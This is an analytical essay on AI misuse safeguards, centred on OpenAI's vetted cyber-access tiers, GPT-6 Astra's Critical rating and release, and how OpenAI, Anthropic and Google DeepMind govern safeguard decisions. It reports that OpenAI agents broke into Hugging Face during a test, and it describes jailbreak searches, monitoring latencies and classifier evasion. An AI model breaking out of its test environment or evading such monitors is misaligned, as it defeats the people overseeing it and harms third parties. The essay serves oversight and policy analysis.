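Safeguards also gain less time against cyber misuse, since an intrusion can take hours instead of months. The model can carry out much of an attack itself, so no physical stage limits how useful its help is. Cyber risk is easier to judge in one respect, because evaluators can test an attack on a copy of real software and so depend less on small trials with human volunteers.

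OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how much the company's ordinary safeguards hinder defenders. It compares how often two models complete security tasks in their standard setting and under Daybreak Blue, an access tier for vetted defenders. Proof-of-concept exploits show that a flaw can be exploited, and red-teaming here means authorised attacks on a client's systems.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
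|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

In the standard setting, Astra gives an honest security tester almost no help on these tasks. Passing the check multiplies the completion rate for exploits by about 38, for an attacker as well as for an honest tester. Daybreak Blue still restricts some requests, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests under it.

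### Checking the person

OpenAI's models scored 27% on capture-the-flag contests, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately flawed systems, in August 2025 and 76% that November. OpenAI began to plan as though each new model could reach its High threshold in cybersecurity, and promised tiered access for defenders. It opened the programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot in February 2026, the same month it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

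OpenAI introduced the tiers in stages. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes extra levels, added in April, for people willing to do more to prove they are defenders. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that the Blue and Red tiers followed in August, together with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that complies more readily with requests for authorised vulnerability research.

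Individual applicants go through government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key to log in. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to meet that requirement. It also restricts requests to systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Organisations apply for their teams through a separate process.

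Identity checks deter people who don't want their names on file. They also make bans harder to evade, and easy evasion was the main weakness of bans on ordinary accounts. But the checks reveal little about intent, so a criminal with a genuine passport and a job at a security firm might well pass. The physical key protects honest members' accounts from takeover, a serious concern because so much misuse has involved stolen credentials. The rule about authorised targets depends largely on honesty, since users can claim that someone else's server is their own.

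Preventing misuse after admission therefore depends heavily on logging and monitoring. OpenAI continues to monitor members' traffic and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. When an ordinary user's account looks risky, OpenAI can move it to a stricter setting, in which the model refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer, or prompt the user to apply for trusted access.

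### What would show that vetting is enough

OpenAI's framework suggests only a gradual release with monitoring as evidence that vetting works, whereas Anthropic's former trusted-user criterion required assurance equivalent to that of the safeguards lifted for those users.

To test equivalence, a developer would have to compare how many attackers could get past the public model's safeguards with how many could get into the vetted programme. Suppose that 1,000 people want a model's help with a serious attack, and red-teaming suggests that 20 of them could get past the safeguards, while 50 could get into the programme by lying or by buying or stealing an account. Vetting would then be the weaker barrier, so the programme would fail the test. Its records might still look excellent, because if it had 20,000 members, only one in 400 would be an attacker.

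Audits could easily miss these attackers. If reviewers picked 600 of those 20,000 accounts at random and recognised every attacker they saw, they would still have about a 22% chance of seeing none. Attackers are also hard to recognise, because the log of a criminal breaking into a network can look the same as that of a consultant hired by the owner to test its security.

Testing the vetting process directly would give better evidence. A developer could pay people to apply with invented employers or borrowed identities, and record how many got in and what it cost them. It could contact the owners of a sample of the systems that members test, to confirm that they had agreed to the testing. After a real intrusion, it could search members' logs for matching activity. The Astra system card describes the rules of OpenAI's programme but gives no results of this kind.

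### Anthropic's split and OpenAI's tiers

Anthropic offers one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the generally available version, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research | Individuals and organisations for cybersecurity; organisations for biology |
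| What they get | The same model with lighter safeguards | The same model with fewer refusals, or for a few customers a specially trained cyber model |
| What the framework asks the company to show | Until February 2026, assurance equivalent to the safeguards it lifts | That the people with access will not use it in a way that risks severe harm |

As written, Anthropic's old criterion was the stricter of the two, but it was part of a standard for CBRN weapons and lapsed with version 3 of the policy. The company no longer commits to proving that its exemptions for trusted users protect as well as the classifiers do.

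The two-name arrangement makes outside testing simpler, because a tester who attacks Fable 5.2 knows roughly which safeguards the public gets. OpenAI's tiers make finer distinctions and admit freelance researchers, who find many vulnerabilities. But admitting individuals also gives impostors more ways to get access, because a person's history is harder to check than a company's.

### Astra's path to release

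Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

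OpenAI had promised to halt further development at this level until it specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra, an OpenAI model still in development at the time, was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

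On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. OpenAI also planned to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of a document that dates mostly from 2023.

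The same post describes the new monitoring of internal work, which uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it watches. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that no such monitoring ran on the model that broke out because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Capability thresholds exist to prevent that mistake, so the 7 August decision to act before the rating was certain looks sensible.

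OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

### The standard OpenAI applied

OpenAI had not published a revised framework by then. The 1 September announcement links to the April 2025 update, and the system card repeats that version's definition of Critical almost word for word. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, in a separate document on complying with Californian and European law.

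OpenAI justified the release with its general rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same wording it uses for High models. It published a list of stronger protections, but no standard that outsiders could use to judge whether they are sufficient.

Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on how one reads it. In its favour, OpenAI slowed down before it was sure of the rating, and it had described its new protections by the time it confirmed the rating. But the halt was partial. Smaller-scale training continued throughout August, and OpenAI later said the two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, not to the rating. The large run also resumed four days before the public learned that the rating was confirmed. On a strict reading, version 2 required all further development of Astra to stop until the Critical standard was written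 down, and OpenAI did not meet that requirement.

OpenAI decided that the safeguards were adequate without having said in advance what adequate meant for a Critical model. That matters more than the lack of a pause, because a pause of any length would have had to end with the same decision. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to deployment, the span it had wanted the revised framework to cover.

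### What the Astra system card reports

The evidence for the rating is strong but not entirely consistent. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating-system kernel to attack, with up to 64 helper agents and no advice. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release when asked. It took control of the kernel within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unreported flaws.

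Irregular, an outside security lab, had Astra attempt 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these limits as a reason to rate the model High, since the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but it took the more cautious view.

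Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into exploits. That score may overstate Astra's ability, because it may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed with the flaw it was given, recalled another from memory and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days during the test.

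The safeguards have to cover both malicious users and a model that attacks something without permission. For misuse, OpenAI considered scenarios such as a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the financial system costing billions of dollars. It assessed risk over whole operations, because a user can combine individually permissible steps across several sessions or accounts.

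The first protection is the model's own refusals. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attack programs had written the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, which partly explains the older model's low score. Attackers can also keep trying, so OpenAI relies heavily on classifiers that read the model's internal activity, a reasoning model that can block answers, and action against accounts.

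OpenAI and outside testers attacked these layers together. Four private red-teaming organisations, which could see which stage of the system had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The card doesn't include the hours they worked, so their result can't be used to put a bound on how hard a jailbreak is to find. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added mitigations. Part of that search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and the automated attackers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which real attackers can't.

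In cybersecurity, testers screened each jailbreak on part of ExploitBench, then ran the full benchmark to see how much of Astra's ability remained. This is a good test of whether a jailbroken Astra can still write exploits, but it could miss a jailbreak that mainly helps someone move through a company's network or stay hidden there. Two of OpenAI's three scenarios would probably need that kind of help.

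Vetted users in the Daybreak Blue setting can use much of the ability that earned the model its rating, since the benchmark results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* come from that setting. For these users, the case for release rests mostly on vetting, which has the least published evidence of any kind of safeguard. OpenAI limited the exposure at first by giving advanced access to a small group of testers, and later expanded that access.

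On 5 November, OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version of Astra trained for security research and for staying within the scope a researcher sets. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model went first to selected customers in the Red tier. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited access because of fears that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

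### The same models without safeguards

In December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report on its hardest simulated company network. AISI had hardened the network and planted no way in. Both models compromised it unaided in every completed run by doing original security research, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended network only that April.

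AISI ran these tests with the safeguards off, so they measure what the models can do and provide no evidence about how well OpenAI's protections work. An ordinary user who asked for the same attack would face refusals, classifiers and possibly a ban. The test was also easier than a real intrusion in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. AISI believes the result supports the Critical rating for both models. The result also fills part of the gap that Irregular's tests left.

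The result does make the safeguards more important, because if an attack costs $168 once the model complies, getting the model to comply is most of the attacker's expense. To measure how well the safeguards work, testers would have to attack the same network through an ordinary account and then through a Daybreak Blue account, and report how far they got each time before OpenAI stopped them.

### When open-weight models catch up

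All these protections apply only to models that run on the systems of the developer or its partners, so they don't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to become available soon, and gave that as a reason for getting its own models to defenders early.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If that holds, an open-weight model about as capable as Astra would appear in March or April 2027. The date is uncertain because the lag can change, and a model that matches Astra on benchmarks may still be worse at long attacks. Attackers would also have to pay for their own computing, although the low cost of AISI's runs suggests this won't stop many of them.

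Safeguards on Astra would then do little to stop attackers who can use the open model instead, and OpenAI could invoke its marginal-risk clause to relax them. But by then the leading companies will probably have better models, whose safeguards will cover the newest six or seven months of capability. A developer's judgment that its cyber safeguards are sufficient therefore applies only for a limited period, and the value of that period depends on how defenders use it.

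In another invented example, attackers with full access to Astra would carry out ten serious intrusions a month, and the safeguards prevent eight of them, or 52 over six and a half months. Suppose defenders also use that time to fix the flaws behind half of the attacks. Once the open model arrives, those fixes prevent five intrusions a month for as long as they last. If they last eleven months, they prevent 55 intrusions, so the delay prevents more intrusions by giving defenders time for repairs than the safeguards block directly.

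Strict vetting therefore has a drawback, because legitimate defenders lose part of their head start while they wait for approval. GPT-6 Cyber arrived two months after Astra, nearly a third of the gap Epoch AI estimates, and then only for selected customers. A looser programme would get more flaws fixed sooner, but would also let in more attackers while the advantage lasted. A developer can weigh these effects only if it knows how many impostors pass its checks.

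Some evidence suggests that defenders can use the time well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. It also says Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. The model also wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same tools. Defenders can use such exploits to decide what to repair first, but a repair protects only the machines whose owners install it.

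## Who writes the report, who decides and who checks

OpenAI wrote the standard that Astra's safeguards had to meet, built the safeguards, arranged most of the tests and decided that the results were good enough before releasing Astra in September 2026. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also judge their own models. How much outsiders should trust these judgments depends partly on how each company divides these jobs among its staff, and partly on whether anyone outside the company could find a mistake.

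### Two people decide at Anthropic

Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, staff compiled the Safeguards Report and recommended whether to deploy. The policy did not specify which team would write it. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the company had met the standard and settled any questions about deployment. If they chose to deploy, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release, but neither body had a vote.

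Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, monitors whether the work has enough resources, and interprets the policy. Anthropic does not explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. In October 2024 it appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post, so one of the two people judging the protections also had a leading role in building the models.

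Version 2 allowed criticism before a decision but did not always require it. Anthropic would ask internal teams that could see the relevant work for feedback on every report, mainly to improve its methods for next time. For high-stakes issues only, it expected to collect feedback from inside and outside the company before the two officials decided.

The 2026 rewrite changed which document is written and when. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic's own subject experts draft a Risk Report, which the chief executive and the officer approve. The report comes out every three to six months, not with each release. A model released between reports gets a system card, and a separate published analysis if it is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed. The officer still approves deployments. But a decision to release a model in June might rely on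 a January report's account of the safeguards, even if attackers had found new methods since.

Version 2 required notice to the board and the Trust before a release. The two officials now share an approved report with them "promptly", so in ordinary cases neither body is guaranteed advance notice. But both now have the veto described earlier, which applies when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little risk. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether it has relied on that argument enough to require their approval.

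Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, because some of the material is very sensitive and the company is growing. Two hundred readers is still a lot for a confidential document, and some of them will know the safeguards well enough to notice if the report overstates them. Anthropic does not say how it chooses these readers.

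### Advice and decision at OpenAI

OpenAI separates the people who judge the evidence from the person who decides. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group approves the threat models, reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards, and sends a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.

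In an appendix to its framework, OpenAI says leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a release by withholding its advice. OpenAI did not limit this rule to emergencies. The rule is useful in an emergency, when the company may need to restrict a product within hours, but OpenAI already has a separate fast-track procedure for those cases.

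Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A member who often advised against release would need the leaders he had frustrated to reappoint him. This arrangement is common for advisory bodies and does not mean that the members hold back, but it makes the group a weaker check than its position in the process suggests.

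OpenAI's board can be a stronger check. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. However, OpenAI does not require the committee to see a decision before release, and a later reversal cannot take back help that users have already received. A reversal within a few weeks could still stop a slow weapons project, but not a quick computer intrusion.

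OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments and to keep an internal record of the group's advice, and employees can ask for a summary. It does not promise to tell the public when leadership has overruled the group, so outsiders cannot learn much from the lack of reported cases.

Google DeepMind gives the decision on a safety case to a committee. Version 2 of its framework listed the company's AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and its Responsibility and Safety Council as examples of suitable governance bodies. Google DeepMind has not explained in its framework how these councils reach a decision, or whether people who wrote a safety case or want the launch can take part in reviewing it. It is therefore unclear whether approval by a committee is stricter than approval by a chief executive, as it appears to be.

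### Whether capability evaluators now certify safeguards

Frontier-risk teams now have to support judgments about safeguards as well as dangerous capabilities, but executives or committees make the decision at all three companies. None of the companies' frameworks names the capability evaluators as authors of the case for the safeguards.

Anthropic's October 2024 announcement of version 2 of its policy described a Frontier Red Team responsible for threat modelling and capability assessments, and a Trust & Safety team that developed the deployment safeguards. A third team drafted the policy, checked the company's compliance and coordinated the work. By that description, the evaluators contributed the threat model and the capability findings, and other people supplied most of the evidence on safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards plan, published the same day, credits the work only to "our teams".

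OpenAI has come closer to combining the jobs. Under its 2023 framework, the Preparedness team reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, while other teams built most of the protections. By December 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a Head of Preparedness, one person who would be responsible for capability evaluations, threat models and mitigations, and for making sure the results informed launch decisions. This is the best evidence that evaluators have taken on safeguards, although the person hired would still have had to persuade the advisory group and leadership.

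| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capability | Frontier Red Team (2024) | Preparedness team |
| Building misuse safeguards | Trust & Safety, with some alignment researchers (2024) | Safety Systems and other teams; from late 2025, the Head of Preparedness also oversees mitigations |
| Writing the case that they suffice | No team named in 2025; "internal subject matter experts" in 2026 | No team named |
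| Judging that case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group advises; chief executive or a designate decides |

The same advisory group at OpenAI, and the same two officials at Anthropic, consider both how dangerous a model is and how well the company has protected it. Below them, the capability evaluators may have lost influence. When companies could justify releasing a model because it lacked dangerous capabilities, the evaluators nearly settled the question. Once a model passes the threshold, their results mainly determine how strong the protections must be, and the release decision depends on evidence from the people who attack and monitor the product.

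### One team or two

The best reason to have one team do both jobs is that the required strength of the safeguards depends on the capability estimate. In the invented calculation used earlier, with ten attackers a year, the safeguards could let 31% of them through if the model made success 2.62 times as likely, but only 12.5% if it made success five times as likely. If evaluators raised their estimate from the lower figure to the higher one while the people building classifiers kept working to the old target, neither team would have made an error in its own work. The classifiers could still pass their test and let through about two and a half times as many attackers as the company had decided to accept.

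A single team would also know earlier that a model may need safeguards. OpenAI intends to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding that it has. Evaluators are usually the first to see that coming, and the early notice matters because building and testing a classifier can take months. Evaluators also have the helpful-only model and the expert graders that red-teamers need to tell whether a jailbroken answer is any good.

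But a team that does both jobs can carry one mistake through the whole argument. If its threat model leaves out experts, the team will test neither whether the model helps experts nor whether the safeguards stop them, and the two omissions will look consistent. Suppose a team misses an important route to harm in one case out of five, and an independent group starting from scratch would notice half of those omissions. Both groups would then miss the route in one case out of ten. A second group that starts from the first group's list of threats will probably notice far fewer omissions, so a separate team helps much less if it only checks the arithmetic.

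People also find it hard to fail their own work. An engineer who has spent six months on a classifier knows its weaknesses, but also knows why each one seemed acceptable. Launch pressure adds to the difficulty. A team that judges both a model's capabilities and its safeguards can relieve that pressure by deciding that the model falls just short of a threshold, or by accepting weaker protections for a model that reaches it. If two teams split these judgments, each controls only one.

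A company can have its evaluators and builders work from one threat model, while a different group attacks the safeguards and reports to someone who is not responsible for the launch date. Outside red-teamers already do part of this job. Anthropic plans to make its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. That would probably improve the safeguards, but it would also make the bounty less useful as a check on the company, because weaker testers' failure to find jailbreaks is only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

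### OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI reorganised these responsibilities just before it had to judge its first model with a Critical rating. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke left in July 2026 as head of safety systems, a post he had held since 2024. He had overseen both model alignment and the Preparedness evaluations, so one manager was already responsible for both measuring risk and protecting against it. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new VP of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

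The next change is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams took over the work by subject, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the move as streamlining before a stock market listing. Constantin concluded that no single team now had a full view of the risks.

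An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, by then described as head of safety. The Next Web added this statement to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

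OpenAI and the newspaper agree that different senior people are responsible for different subjects, but disagree on whether those people still form a team. For judging whether safeguards are sufficient, it matters most that someone compares the subjects. Biology and cybersecurity need different evidence, so specialist leaders make sense. But without a common method, one leader could accept a classifier that catches 95% of dangerous requests while another insisted on a minimum number of red-team hours, and leadership would have no way to tell which product carried more risk. By OpenAI's account, Jain can make that comparison. By the newspaper's account, it would fall to the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews every covered deployment under the framework anyway.

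OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one vice-president raises a related concern. A manager responsible for both can get safety work into a model's training early, when it is easiest to do, but she also has to deal with any finding that would stop a training run she wants to finish. Anthropic similarly gave its Responsible Scaling Officer's job to its chief science officer. Both arrangements make it more important that someone outside the line of command can see the evidence, though neither proves that any particular safeguard is weak.

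### What outside testers can do

The UK's AI Security Institute can report the attacks it finds, but it has no power to stop a release. OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card while one of the attacks the institute had found was still unpatched.

Outside experts' access also depends largely on the company. OpenAI promises outside stress-testing of safeguards only if it decides that a deployment warrants it and high-quality testing is available. Its Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent expert opinions but does not have to. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy was firmer, saying that the company would consult outside experts when assessing safeguards and would notify a relevant US government body if a model needed more than the company's ordinary protections. Version 3.4 says that Anthropic will "usually" seek outside feedback on a Risk Report, and its governance commitments no longer include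 notifying the government.

Outside evaluators also rely on employees to explain what they are looking at. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

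OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It gave no further detail, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company needs rules about what employees share with outside evaluators, who may see trade secrets or working attacks. But if employees can't tell what the rules allow, their safest choice is to share less, and METR would then learn less from the next investigation. The three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors into the company.

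### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Of the three companies, Anthropic has written the most detailed rules for outside review. The reviewer gets a private version of the Risk Report, redacted only where the law requires it or to protect Anthropic's legal rights. The reviewer then publishes comments on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, which main claims the reviewer disputes, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

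A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither may the people doing the review or anyone above them in their organisation, and none of them may be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers with a reason to be candid, which excludes teams that depend entirely on contracts with companies like it. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer.

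Anthropic must arrange a review only when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model, a label the policy ties to automating AI research, and omits so much that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. A model that had dangerous biological abilities but was not "highly capable" would not require a review, however heavily Anthropic redacted the section on its safeguards. The Trust can close this gap by requesting a review of any Risk Report or part of one.

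The requirement may soon apply anyway. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR, a reviewer with access, had already said in a November review that the August Risk Report understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. The disagreement was not about misuse, but it was public, and someone reading only the Risk Report could not easily have reached METR's conclusion.

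The expertise required of reviewers and the timing of the review limit how much it could reveal about misuse safeguards. Anthropic requires reviewers to have significant expertise in evaluating dangerous capabilities and tendencies, but does not mention experience in breaking safeguards. A reviewer could meet the written requirement and still be unable to tell whether 1,700 hours of red-teaming were used well. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Because the report covers models already in use, the comments are more likely to influence the next decision than the one under review.

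Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. This review can show whether the right people approved a report, but not whether the safeguards described in it work. Checking procedures can still uncover substantive problems. Anthropic's own review of the policy's first year, published in 2024, found that some capability evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. But Anthropic chose what to examine and what to publish in that review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, values the new Risk Reports for their transparency but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

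### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews whether its mitigations are adequate when it decides to deploy a model, and how it uses third parties to assess whether those mitigations work. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum level of effectiveness for mitigations and doesn't require companies to hire an outside tester for each model. Its main effect is to make a company's own promises enforceable, so its strength depends on how firmly the company words them.

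OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. Under the framework, the company "may" consult outside experts on whether its mitigations are sufficient, and "may" have them stress-test the safeguards of a model that is approaching a new risk tier. This wording would make it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken either commitment. The framework is firmer about deployment, stating that OpenAI will not deploy a model without further mitigations if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels.

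The legal definition of harm is also wider than the one in OpenAI's own policy. The governance framework covers a model's material contribution to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is far below the scale that the Preparedness Framework calls severe. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would count only under the governance framework. OpenAI uses almost the same capability thresholds in both documents, but safeguards that make a pandemic sufficiently unlikely might not be enough for smaller attacks, which are probably easier to carry out.

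The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about safeguards. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to test whether their mitigations work as planned and whether someone could get around them, including by jailbreaking. They agree to test a mitigation more thoroughly when the case for release depends more heavily on it. They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone suitable. Each company defines the level of risk it accepts.

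To meet the Code, OpenAI writes a justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. Stating these conditions could be one of the most useful requirements for misuse safeguards, because a company has to decide in advance what would change its mind. A developer might write, for instance, that its case fails if a universal jailbreak stays public for more than two weeks. OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Its examples include further training, riskier uses of the model and serious incidents. They don't include a new jailbreak, but the general wording would cover one. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes.

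The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what the standards will be. An accountant could check whether a company followed its own procedures, but an auditor would need to know how to attack the safeguards to check whether they work.
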